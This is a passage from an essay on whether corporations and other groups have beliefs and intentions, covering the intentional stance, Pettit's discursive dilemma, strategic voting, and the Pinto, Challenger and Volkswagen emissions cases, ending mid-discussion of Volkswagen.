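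Peter French had reached a similar conclusion without relying on prediction. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), he pointed to a corporation's "internal decision structure", which consists of an organisation chart showing who may decide what, and rules, usually contained in company policy, for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. His example was Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. The executives who voted for it might each have had private motives, but French held that if they followed the procedure, and joining the cartel carried out company policy, the corporation had acted for reasons of its own. Critics such as Manuel Velasquez replied that only the people who carry out a corporate act can intend it.

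William Weaver thought that French had left the idea of corporate beliefs and desires largely undeveloped, and in *Corporations as Intentional Systems* (1998) he used Dennett's work to fill the gap. The two accounts fit together. Dennett's stance requires a reason to expect good design, and a firm's decision structure could provide one, since people set it up to turn information into decisions that serve the firm's purposes. The structure is weaker evidence that the firm has a mind, because an observer who knows the organisation chart, the policy and the people in each post can often predict the decision without ascribing any mental states to the corporation.

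The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives two reasons to treat "Ford believes" as more than a useful metaphor. First, we hold organisations literally responsible for what they do, as in lawsuits against tobacco companies, and this seems to presuppose that they literally intended it. Second, ascriptions that predict well are more likely to be true than ones that don't, although the article concedes that false theories sometimes predict well too. The first reason is weaker, because a court may have practical grounds for making a company pay whether or not the company has a mind.

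### The car and its driver

The philosopher Marvin Backes has questioned whose behaviour we are predicting when we predict what a firm will do. A motorist can tell that the car in front will stop at a red light, pull away when it turns green and slow down in heavy traffic. The motorist is really predicting the driver, who is responsible for what the car does, and nobody concludes that the car has beliefs. Backes generalises: if a distinct system Y is responsible for the behaviour of X, then in predicting X we are really predicting Y. Executives are responsible for Ford's prices much as a driver is for a car's movements, so the Ford example would show only that executives have beliefs, which nobody doubts.

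As it stands, the condition is too broad. A person's neurons are responsible for the person's behaviour, but we do not conclude that predicting the person is really predicting the neurons. Backes could restrict the condition to cases where Y has beliefs of its own, so that it would not apply to people and their neurons. The restricted version fits a firm with one dominant owner very well. It fits less well where several people's votes combine under a rule, because then no one person controls the outcome. For instance, a unanimity rule might make a board cautious even if none of its directors is.

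Backes explains some cases of this kind by the beliefs of individual members. Suppose that no officer in the navy personally thinks it right to fire on a certain ship, but the rules of engagement require it and the navy fires. The navy seems to have believed something that no officer did. Backes replies that each officer also believes that officers should follow the rules, and this belief is enough to predict the gunfire. Each officer has conflicting views, as people often do at work.

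That reply relies on more than a count of who believes what. On the simplest individualist account, which the philosopher Anthony Quinton defended in 1975, a group believes something when all or most of its members do. Margaret Gilbert devised cases to show that this cannot be right, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells one about a company whose dress code committee and telephone system committee have the same members. Every member thinks spandex is unsuitable for the office and knows that the others think so too. We would say that the dress code committee believes spandex is unsuitable, but not that the telephone committee does, even though the members' opinions are the same in both.

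An individualist can explain the committee case by citing each committee's purpose. The members use their opinions about spandex in one meeting but not the other because they know which committee is meeting. So the more defensible form of individualism explains a firm's behaviour by its members' beliefs together with its organisational form, including the roles that members believe they occupy. This version is much richer than Quinton's and harder to refute.

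### What is left to predict once the executives are known

Even if we sometimes apply the intentional stance to a firm directly, we may gain nothing by it. Backes argues that firms fail the test of predictive gain, as the lectern did, because once we ascribe to Ford's executives a desire to avoid losses and a belief about what buyers will do, we can already predict the discount, and we learn nothing more by ascribing the same attitudes to Ford.

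Most people who could predict the discount, however, could not name a Ford executive. They start from what a car maker needs and infer what its executives probably want. Backes could reply that "whoever runs Ford will want to avoid losses" is still a claim about people, and that may well be true. But a forecaster who says "Ford wants to avoid losses" has the same information as one who says "whoever runs Ford wants to avoid losses", and will make the same forecast, so successful forecasts cannot show which description is correct.

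Defenders of group belief can also ask why the test should be so strict for firms. If a more detailed description of a thing's parts meant that it had no beliefs, Dennett's stockbroker would have none once the Martians described his particles. But the comparison is awkward for these defenders because executives, unlike particles, have beliefs. A description of the broker's particles leaves out buying and selling, but a description of Ford's executives can still include losses, prices and customers. The second description therefore keeps the pattern but attributes it to the executives instead of the firm.

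The defender's case would be stronger with an example in which observers can reliably predict the group but not its members, even knowing the members' roles. Backes considers it an open question whether any convincing examples exist. A firm whose conduct stays the same through several changes of management may not qualify, because an individualist will expect each new manager to take on the same role, with the same bonus scheme, and so to act much as the last one did.

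### Beliefs or working assumptions?

Some philosophers agree that groups have attitudes of their own but deny that these are beliefs. They say that a group *accepts* a proposition, meaning that the group adopts it as a basis for action. For the length of a trial, a barrister can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. An airline's finance committee might budget for oil at $70 a barrel because a round, cautious number makes planning easier, even though nobody on the committee expects that price.

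Several reasons support putting the views of groups in this class. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence alone, whereas groups often adopt views that suit their goals. A committee can also change its official view by voting, whereas a person cannot start believing something at will. On some accounts, belief also involves a feeling that the proposition is true, and a committee has no feelings.

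Backes points out that interpretationists cannot easily resist this, because belief and acceptance can produce the same behaviour. If a woman who wants to reach the bank turns left, we cannot tell whether she believes the bank is on the left or merely accepts it for now. Similarly, Ford will discount its large vehicles whether it believes or merely accepts the relevant claim. So an interpretationist could say that successful prediction shows that a group has beliefs or acceptances, without saying which.

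The barrister example is hard to reconcile with Tollefsen's suggestion that accepting something involves believing it to some degree. A better reply is to check whether the proposition also guides the firm's other decisions, because people usually accept a proposition for a particular purpose, while their beliefs affect everything they do. If the airline budgets for oil at $70 but buys fuel in advance as though it expected $85, then $70 was a working assumption. If it uses $70 when it buys fuel, orders aircraft and negotiates wages, an interpretationist has as good a reason to ascribe the belief to the airline as to a person who behaved in the same way. Observers could often distinguish belief from acceptance after a year of varied decisions, though not from one left turn. For forecasting, it matters more which decisions the attitude affects than whether it is called belief or acceptance.

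### A board that contradicts itself

The most influential argument for group agents rests on the claim that a firm's judgements can differ from those of every member. Suppose a three-person board is deciding whether to launch a product. The directors all agree that the company should launch if and only if demand will hold and the plant will be ready.

| | Demand will hold | The plant will be ready | Launch |
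|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance director | Yes | No | No |
| Sales director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. Most directors believe that demand will hold, most believe that the plant will be ready, and most believe that the company should not launch. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. A majority can find that there was a contract, and a majority can find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while most of the judges find the defendant not liable. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, called the general form of the problem the discursive dilemma.

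The board could let the votes on the two premises decide. The company would then launch, because both premises pass, even though two of its three directors think it should not. Or the board could let the vote on the launch decide. The company would then not launch, but it would have no settled view of why. Denying either premise would restore consistency, but the votes give no basis for choosing between them.

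A cleverer voting rule will not help. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that when a group must judge two propositions and their conjunction, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of views, provided that each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which view.
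- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgements are complete and consistent, so it accepts exactly one of each proposition and its denial, and never contradicts itself.

The proof is short for a board of three. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters can matter, and that a given number must have the same effect on every proposition. If two directors accept a proposition, one accepts its denial, and the board must adopt exactly one of the pair. So whenever the directors split two to one, the board must either always side with the majority or always side with the minority. In the table, the premises about demand and the plant have two supporters each, and the launch has one. The board therefore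 contradicts itself under either rule, because siding with the majority means accepting both premises and rejecting the launch, and siding with the minority means rejecting both premises and accepting the launch.

Similar reasoning applies to larger boards with an odd number of members. The conditions fail sooner on a board with an even number, because a proposition and its denial have equal support in a tie, so the rule would have to accept both or neither.

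A real board avoids the problem by giving up one of the conditions. Letting the chief executive decide everything violates anonymity, and then "the firm's view" is just the chief executive's. Requiring unanimity violates completeness because it leaves many questions unanswered. A board whose directors think alike may never produce the pattern of votes that causes the problem, but it cannot count on this. Voting on the premises violates systematicity because the votes on the launch itself no longer count.

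### Does consistency make the group an agent?

Pettit argues that groups with a purpose come under heavy pressure to let their judgements on the premises decide the conclusion, even if they never vote on several questions in one sitting. His example is a political party whose members vote in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to increase other spending. Every member may have been consistent throughout, yet a majority could now favour an increase that the two earlier decisions rule out. A party that let all three votes stand would become a laughing-stock. It could sometimes revoke an old commitment, but nobody would take it seriously if it always did. It must therefore often let its past judgements settle new ones, which Pettit calls collectivising reason.

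The result can be a judgement that no member shares. Pettit imagines that the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. If there are three employees and each rejects a different condition, every condition still passes by two votes to one. The company therefore gives up the pay rise, although all three employees think it should not.

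On Pettit's view, such a group is a subject distinct from its members. It could not exist without them, but it forms attitudes that may be quite unlike theirs, and it keeps those attitudes consistent over time, as an agent should. He admits that it is an odd subject, because it has no senses of its own, judges things true or false without degrees of confidence, and seldom has views on anything beyond its members' shared purpose.

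The example defeats Quinton's view. Polling the employees about the pay rise would lead an observer to the wrong prediction, while noting the company's stated views on danger, protection and pay would lead to the right one. The example is less effective against an individualist who also considers organisational form, because anyone who knows how the three employees voted on each premise, and the rule for combining the votes, can work out the decision. The two sides disagree about whether that calculation describes how a group agent makes up its mind or shows that there is no need to mention one.

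There is also a puzzle about how such an agent could begin. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, observes that on Pettit's account a collection of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason at the collective level. But it seems that only an agent could do this, so the group would already have to be one. One solution is for the members to take the first step as individuals. For example, three founders can each sign articles that bind the company to its recorded decisions, without the company itself signing anything. This removes the circularity, but it also gives the individualist another event that can be explained without mentioning a group agent.

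### Directors who vote against what they believe

So far the directors have voted honestly, but the finance director has a reason not to, because he or she believes that demand will hold but opposes the launch. If the board decides by voting on the premises, an honest vote from the finance director will lead to a launch. Voting against "demand will hold" would defeat that premise by two to one and so prevent the launch.

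The sales director can do the same with the premise about the plant. If neither trusts the other to stop the launch, both may vote against both premises. The company will then have recorded that demand will not hold and that the plant will not be ready, although a majority of the board believed the opposite in each case. If the majority was right, the company has acquired two false beliefs because two competent people did what they thought best for it.

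In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen (2019) argues that strategic voting of this kind undermines the case for group agents, even by the interpretationist's own standard. An observer who had seen the company's full order book would conclude that the company ought to believe demand will hold, and would wrongly ascribe that belief to it. The observer can make sense of the mistake only by looking inside the company and ascribing beliefs and desires to each director.

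In Moen's own example, the three members of a political party vote on whether greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, whether the party should support cuts if they do, and whether to support cuts. All three accept the science, but two oppose cuts, so they vote against the first premise. The party therefore denies a well-established fact that all its members believe. The example's weakness is that the same two members also reject the second premise, so honest votes would have been enough to defeat the policy. Moen treats the lie as an easy precaution in case others change their minds or lie themselves. The finance director on the launch board has a stronger motive to lie, because an honest vote there would change the outcome.

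List and Pettit recognised this difficulty, and in *Group Agency* (2011) they looked for procedures under which honesty would be each member's best policy. They showed that a procedure encourages honesty if the group decides each proposition separately and extra support for a proposition never turns a yes into a no. But a company that decides each proposition separately again faces the problem of contradictory majority decisions. Moen reports that when the propositions are logically connected, the only procedures that reliably meet both requirements are degenerate, such as letting one person dictate or letting the group overrule its members even when they are unanimous.

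List and Pettit also suggested changing what members want. If the finance director cared more about getting the demand forecast right than about stopping the launch, the director would lose nothing by voting honestly. They thought this might happen where people esteem those who put the group's reasoning first, but admitted that it is hard to see how to achieve this. Moen sees this as a concession, because the intentional stance has to work on real groups, and a theory that needs unusually high-minded members does not describe them. Discussion before the vote doesn't solve the problem either, since a director who has heard everyone promise to oppose the launch may still vote against a premise in case somebody is lying.

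Giving each question to separate experts can also produce odd results. Moen borrows a case from Franz Dietrich and List in which one subgroup decides the first premise and another decides the second. In a company, the marketing team might decide that demand will hold, and the engineers might decide that the plant will be ready. If the marketers privately doubt that the plant will be ready and the engineers privately doubt that demand will hold, the company will launch a product that everyone in both teams expects to fail.

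Moen makes a strong case against the idea that a firm's recorded judgements reliably follow the evidence. How far this undermines prediction depends on how often members misreport and whether their misreporting affects what the firm does next. The inflated forecasts in the airline study were a case of misreporting, yet a profit goal still fitted the rise in fares before departure. A firm's false belief can also be a good basis for predicting what it will do. If the board's recorded view that demand will not hold leads the company to cancel orders for parts and dismiss its temporary staff, the company is behaving as an agent with that false belief would, and an observer who has read the minutes can predict the dismissals.

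The intentional stance is less reliable for groups than for people. A defender of group agents might object that firms are no worse, since individuals deceive themselves too. Moen considers a woman who denies the evidence on global warming because she does not want to consume less. Her wants may distort her judgement, but a board, unlike her, contains smaller agents who believe the truth and vote against it. An observer who can identify those members will often make better predictions by considering them instead of the board as a whole. This does not show that the stance is useless for groups, and Moen does not claim that it is.

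### Recognising an agent by dealing with it

A defender of group agents need not rely on prediction alone. Pettit's *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* distinguishes between evidence of how a system interacts with its impersonal surroundings and evidence of how it interacts with other agents. Both may be relevant for a person, but Pettit holds that in practice only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent. The group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments. Pettit (2023) accordingly includes a capacity for commitment and a voice, which the group must construct, among the elements of group agency.

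Suppose a brewery promises to buy a farmer's whole barley crop next year, and the manager who signed the contract then leaves. The farmer writes to the brewery, and a stranger replies that the brewery stands by its promise but would like delivery a week later. In spring the farmer complains about a late payment, and a different stranger apologises and pays. The farmer has dealt with three people, but the other party to the contract has been the brewery throughout. Nobody could have dealings like these with the lectern or a thermostat, however well they predicted its behaviour.

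Although Pettit is one of the leading believers in group agents, he thinks the kind of evidence an outside forecaster collects is not enough to show that a firm has intentions. Many of the objections to Tollefsen's argument could therefore succeed without refuting Pettit.

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit sorts opponents by the kind of fiction they take a group agent to be. Quinton treats it as an expressive fiction, because he takes talk of the group's mind to be only metaphor. It would be a pragmatic fiction if its agency really belonged to one or more other individuals, as a car's apparent agency belongs to its driver. It would be a theoretical fiction if social theory could do without it, which is close to what Moen argued in 2019. Pettit rejects all three views, and in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* he denies that such groups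 are mere fronts for individuals. Moen again takes the opposing side in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023).

The farmer's experience does count against the idea that the brewery is a front. If it were, the promise should really belong to someone behind it, and the most obvious candidate has left. But the letters are clearer evidence that the brewery can take on obligations than that it has beliefs, because people can agree to treat almost anything as a party to a contract if someone is willing to answer letters on its behalf.

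### Roles without a corporate mind

Kirk Ludwig builds an individualist account on that sort of agreement. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (Ludwig, 2017) starts from the fact that a corporation can continue while successive staff fill the same posts, which makes it seem independent of people. Ludwig explains this by what philosophers call status functions, which depend on collective acceptance. A banknote, for example, can buy bread only because people collectively accept that it can. Ludwig argues that institutional roles are a special case, in which a person has the status function and performs it partly by acting intentionally in the role.

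On this account, the brewery's promise consists of a manager intentionally signing a document, in a role whose signature people accept as binding on later managers and on a pool of money. When the manager leaves, the obligation passes to whoever takes over the role. It is therefore legitimate and convenient to say "The brewery intends to buy the barley", and facts about people, their roles and what others accept make this true without any further agent having to intend anything.

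Ludwig's account explains how "the firm" can survive all of its members, and it also explains the examples that were a problem for Quinton. The two committees with the same members differ because the members have different roles in each. The launch that most of the board opposes goes ahead because the directors accept the outcome of a certain procedure as the company's decision.

Pettit and Ludwig can agree on every forecast. Both expect the brewery to buy the barley after the manager has gone, and both expect the directors' roles to matter. They disagree about whether the company is itself one of the agents involved. Ludwig counts fewer agents, which is an advantage if the two accounts explain equally well. Pettit needs to show that if we treat every firm as only a set of people in roles, there is something we cannot explain, or cannot do in our dealings with firms. The discursive dilemma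 was meant to show this, but an account based on roles can accommodate the dilemma by including the voting rule among the facts about roles.

### Two agents that would do the same thing

In *Formalising the Intentional Stance* (2024), Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and a co-author use mathematics to make Dennett's idea more exact. They describe a system only by its inputs and outputs, and ask when an observer can consistently interpret it as having states that combine something like beliefs with something like desires. They prove that every system in their framework has at least one such interpretation, though it may be as trivial as Dennett's account of the lectern. The fact that such an interpretation fits a system is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the system has a mind.

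The same behaviour can also fit several interpretations that are not trivial. Suppose a drug company will pay up to £4 million for the rights to an untested medicine, which will be worth nothing if it fails. Perhaps the company thinks that success is 40 per cent likely and would be worth £10 million. Or it may think that success is 80 per cent likely and would be worth £5 million. The expected value is £4 million in both cases:

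0.4 × £10 million = 0.8 × £5 million = £4 million

An observer who knows only what the company will bid cannot tell whether it doubts the medicine will succeed but expects a large gain if it does, or is confident of success but expects a smaller gain. Another kind of decision might help to show which. Suppose somebody offers the company a contract that pays £1 million if the medicine succeeds. A doubtful company would pay up to £400,000 for it, and a confident one up to £800,000. If the company pays £700,000, the first interpretation does not fit, unless the company had some other reason to want the contract, such as pleasing the seller.

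A single person's bids would be just as ambiguous, but in a company both interpretations may be right, each about different people. The research department may be confident of a modest success, while the commercial department thinks a success would be large but seriously doubts there will be one. The two could agree on a bid of £4 million without discovering that they disagreed about the medicine. An interpretationist asked how likely the company thought success was could give either number until the company faced a decision on which the departments would differ. The answer would then depend on which department had the authority to make that decision.

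## What goes wrong when a model of an organisation is treated as an agent?

A forecaster can say that a drug company "thinks" an untested medicine is worth £4 million without knowing which of its departments are hopeful and which are doubtful. This is harmless if the forecaster uses the description only to predict bids. It becomes a mistake when the forecaster assumes that a single mind actually made the bid. This mistake is called reification, or treating an abstraction, such as a model, as a thing that acts. It matters most when people try to blame, punish or reform an organisation, because the decision-maker they have in mind may exist only in their model.

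### How the circle closes

Suppose a bank closes forty branches in five years, most of them in poor districts. An observer might reason as follows:

1. The bank keeps closing branches in poor districts, so perhaps it wants to be rid of poor customers.
2. That goal fits the record.
3. The bank therefore closed its branch by the old mill because it wants to be rid of poor customers.
4. If the bank closes another branch in a poor district, that is further proof. If it closes one in a rich suburb, it is covering its tracks, and if it offers a free account to people on low incomes, it is buying good publicity.

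Steps 1 and 2 are a reasonable start, since the as-if goal they ascribe may predict well. Step 3 treats a summary of the closures as their cause. Inferring a cause from its effects is often sound, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. But the doctor knows that fevers have other causes and can test for the infection. The observer of the bank knows only that the goal fits the closures, and several other explanations might fit too. The branches in poor districts may have the oldest leases, or a property manager may close whichever branch has the fewest visitors.

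Finding a goal that fits an organisation's past behaviour is a low standard, because an observer can find one for almost any behaviour, even a lectern standing still. The political scientist Graham Allison, half in jest, called this a "rationality theorem".

Step 4 fails for a different reason. A new closure supports the goal only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation than under a rival one. Suppose a bank that wanted to shed poor customers would make 80 per cent of its closures in poor districts, and a bank that was merely letting old leases run out would make 75 per cent of them there. Each new closure in a poor district multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 80/75, or about 1.07. Ten independent closures of this kind would not quite double the odds. A closure in a rich suburb should lower the odds by a fifth, because the first bank would make 20 per cent of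 its closures there and the second 25 per cent. If an observer counts that closure as proof of cunning instead, closures support the goal wherever they happen and can no longer test it.

### Evidence from outside the circle

Better evidence comes from facts that the rival explanations predict differently, such as the contents of the bank's documents. If these show that directors discussed how to lose poor customers before the closures began, the closures are no longer the only evidence for that goal. A list of branches sorted by lease expiry date would instead suggest that the bank closed branches as their leases ran out. Who wrote a document, when, and for which readers also matters, since a memo written afterwards to justify a decision may have played no part in it.

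Another test is how the bank responds to obstacles, the same test of robustness that the supermarket chain passed. If a regulator ordered the bank to keep the mill branch open, people at the bank would probably try shorter hours or a higher minimum balance if they wanted to drive poor customers away, but not if the lease was the reason for closing it.

The options an organisation refuses can be even stronger evidence of its aims. Suppose a credit union offers to take over the bank's smallest accounts at no cost, and the bank says no. If a bank that wanted to be rid of those customers would refuse 10 per cent of the time, and a bank with no such aim would refuse 70 per cent of the time, the refusal divides the odds that the bank has this aim by seven, which more than cancels the evidence from the ten closures.

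Even good evidence of this kind shows only that somebody at the bank was pursuing the goal, not how many people shared it or whether the rest of the bank was working towards something else.

### What a single mind can hide

Richard Cyert and James March's classic *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes a firm as a coalition without one set of goals. Its managers, workers, shareholders and others want different things and never fully settle their differences. The coalition survives because each department works on its own part of the problem, the firm sets targets only at levels that several parties can accept, and managers attend to conflicting demands one at a time.

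Suppose a furniture maker's sales staff complain about late deliveries in spring, and the factory runs overtime. In autumn the accountants complain about the wage bill, so the factory cuts the overtime and deliveries slip again. Neither group's goals have changed during the year, but the factory has responded to a different complaint each time. An observer who treats the firm as a single agent will wrongly conclude that it changed its priorities, or that it never meant its promises to customers.

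In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Allison compared three ways of explaining what a government does. The *rational actor* model treats the government as one decision-maker choosing the best means to its ends. The *organisational process* model treats the government's actions as the output of large organisations following standard procedures. The *governmental politics* model treats them as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and degrees of influence.

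The Soviet launch sites in Cuba show how much the choice of model can affect an explanation. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but the crews in Cuba built the sites without camouflage and in the same layout as sites at home, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. Anyone using the rational actor model has to find a reason for both the secrecy and the lack of camouflage, and might decide that Moscow secretly wanted the Americans to see the missiles. The organisational explanation is that different people handled the shipping and the building, and the builders did what they had always done in the Soviet Union, where nobody had needed to hide a launch site.

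On the American side, Allison explained the choice of a naval blockade partly by bargaining. Some of President Kennedy's advisers pressed for an air strike and others for the blockade. The outcome depended on who argued for each option, whom the president trusted, and what the air force said it could guarantee.

The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected in 1992 that Allison had made the rational actor too simple, since a single decision-maker can also face uncertainty and have several goals. The objection is fair, so a failed prediction from a crude unitary model does not rule out a better one. But a richer unitary model is even easier to fit to whatever happened, so the independent evidence matters more.

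In Understanding Society's *Mistakes by organizations* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Little argues that a person's mistake is typically a miscalculation, whereas an organisation can go badly wrong even when each of its units has acted fairly sensibly, much as the airline's departments did when they set its fares. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* adds that a person usually avoids doing two things that defeat each other, while an organisation may do both because separate offices chose them. A reader of the 2023 post doubted that organisations make mistakes at all. A failed project may have been a success for the executive who wanted it on a CV and for the employee who needed a job until the market improved, so there may be no shared ranking of outcomes by which to call it a mistake.

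### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British management theorist Stafford Beer coined the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does", which seems to recommend step 3. Under this maxim, observers should ignore mission statements and look at results. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, takes the maxim in a strong sense, arguing that it is useful to start by assuming an institution's results are precisely what it was designed to produce, because "the machine is never broken".

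The maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does may be a helpful starting assumption for someone who has read only the mission statement, but as a conclusion it would mean that no organisation could fail at its purpose. The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten. By the maxim, the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is to cure two-thirds of them, and the purpose of the New York bus system is to emit carbon dioxide. Alexander thinks it obvious that the hospital is trying to cure everyone and that the emissions are a side effect. In his experience, people who use the phrase tend to pick the result they most dislike and call it the real aim.

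Hundreds of readers replied, and Alexander answered some of them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title abbreviates the maxim. One reader offered a more careful version, also Beer's, that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Alexander's counterexample is Iranian intelligence, which has constantly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes that it is trying to keep them out can still predict that it will question security staff and intercept messages, but without that assumption they would have no idea what it will do next. Attributing a goal to an organisation can therefore help predict its efforts even when the goal is a poor guide to the results.

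He applies the same test to the hospital. If its cure rate were on course to reach 70 per cent, nobody there would accept a plan to bring it back down to 66. If somebody offered a cheap way to raise the rate, the hospital would eventually adopt it. We would expect both responses if the hospital's goal were to cure as many patients as possible, but not if it were to cure two-thirds of them.

The best reply to Alexander is based on Beer's work as a consultant. One reader pointed out that consultants constantly hear managers defend a system by restating its purpose. Once the managers know the results and keep the system anyway, they have in practice accepted those results, whatever they say about its purpose. Another reader argued, without appealing to intentions, that the system produces this outcome as reliably as if someone had designed it to, so nobody should treat each occurrence as a one-off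 or expect a small repair to stop it.

Read this way, the maxim is good advice for taking the design stance. Someone who follows it looks at an organisation's rules and incentives, and expects the same results until somebody changes them. But those results don't show what people want. Alexander accepts much of this but thinks "purpose" is the wrong word, and he is right, because a reader who is told that a police force's purpose is to tolerate crime will look for someone who wants crime.

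Another reader suggested asking whether the system would switch if it could keep the good result and lose the bad one. This is the test of refused options again, and Alexander's answer shows its limits. Suppose a charity helps the poor and pays its chief executive a fortune. The board, staff and donors would gladly cut the salary if the poor got just as much help, but the chief executive would not. Whether "the charity" would switch depends on how those people bargain, as in Cyert and March's account of the firm.

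### The Ford Pinto memo

In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published "Pinto Madness", Mark Dowie's article about the Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it and start a fire. Dowie reported that Ford had known of the danger and had calculated that letting people burn was cheaper than fixing the car. The evidence readers remembered was an internal Ford memo that weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the value of the lives it would save.

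| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the improvement | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |

The benefits come to about $49.5 million, far less than the cost. Ford wrote the memo in 1973, some three years after the Pinto went on sale, for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. In it, Ford argued against a rule the agency was considering on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The memo would be damning if it recorded how Ford chose the Pinto's fuel tank, but it doesn't. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, the accidents were rollovers, and the $200,000 for a life was the agency's own figure.

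The law professor Gary Schwartz set most of this out in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). He also questioned Dowie's estimate of at least 500 burn deaths, since the agency had counted 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after being hit from behind. The corrections have been slow to spread. Years later, a WardsAuto columnist mentioned exploding Pintos in a piece about Toyota, and acknowledged the inaccuracy only after a Ford manager referred him to Schwartz's article.

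Readers who already believed that Ford had traded lives for money took the memo as proof, though it addressed a different question. Even careful scholars fell into this circular reasoning, described above. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, criticised the habit of explaining corporate wrongdoing as cold calculation, yet described the Pinto documents as showing Ford executives weighing the cost of a redesign against deaths.

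There is evidence against Ford even without the memo. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court described evidence that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and that changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank at considerably higher speeds. This is evidence that Ford rejected an available fix, and it concerns the car and the type of accident in question. It supports the claim that particular managers accepted a known risk to save money.

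Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that there was never a "decision" to market an unsafe car. In their account, the Pinto was the routine outcome of separate subunits within Ford, and the industry and its regulations shaped what each subunit considered normal. Little reads the case the same way. The reader who doubted that organisations make mistakes objected that some ignorance is too convenient to excuse, and that executives who cut safety work to improve short-term results reveal their preferences even if they never choose a particular disaster.

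The objection is strong against any individual who saw the test results and turned down the fix. It is weaker as a defence of the original story, in which the company acted as a single mind that added up the deaths and went ahead. Anyone looking for the culprit in that story would look for whoever approved the memo, but that person was arguing about rollovers in 1973.

### The *Challenger* launch

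On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. A presidential commission found that NASA, the US space agency, had known for years about damage to the seals. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned in a teleconference that the cold might stop the seals from working, but NASA went ahead with the launch.

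The commission also described production pressure, broken rules and information kept from senior officials. Most people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule. Vaughan drew the same conclusion, and chose the case because it looked like a good example of organisational misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that "amoral, calculating managers" had seemed to have acted recklessly.

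In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she came to reject that explanation. She decided that misconduct required broken rules, so she compared the three most controversial violations in the commission's report with NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that all three actions had followed the rules. She dropped her hypothesis and began to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

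In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan identified a process that she named the normalisation of deviance. Engineers saw unexpected damage to a seal, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. When similar damage appeared on a later flight, it no longer looked like a warning, because they had already accepted damage like it. Accepting worse damage then took only a small extension of the same reasoning. In a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, she writes that engineers and managers together arrived at an understanding that "allowed them to carry on as if nothing was wrong". According to the publisher's summary, she concluded that the launch decision was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct.

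The Challenger launch is also hard to explain as a calculated risk. Waiting would have delayed the launch by a few days, while the accident stopped shuttle flights for 32 months. Managers weighing the two would have waited if they had thought disaster at all likely, so the launch makes sense as a calculation only if they thought the danger was very small. Vaughan's history explains why they thought so, which we can't infer from the ascribed goal of staying on schedule.

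Vaughan's account explains those nine years better than the final evening, when the engineers objected and managers at their own company overruled them. One can accept that years of reassuring analyses had made the risk look ordinary and still think those managers should have listened. The official investigation into the loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 found much the same pattern in how NASA handled foam that broke off and struck the shuttle. This is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's account than it seems, because she worked for the investigating board and wrote chapter 8 of its report.

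### A plan that people did hold

Sometimes the suspicious reading is correct. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the United States to cheating on emissions tests, and accepted a statement of facts that describes a deliberate plan. Around 2006, supervisors in the company's engine development department realised they could not build a diesel engine that would meet the new American limits on nitrogen oxides and still sell well. Engineers working under them wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing a standard test, ran the emissions controls fully during the test, and cut them back on the road, where the car could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount.

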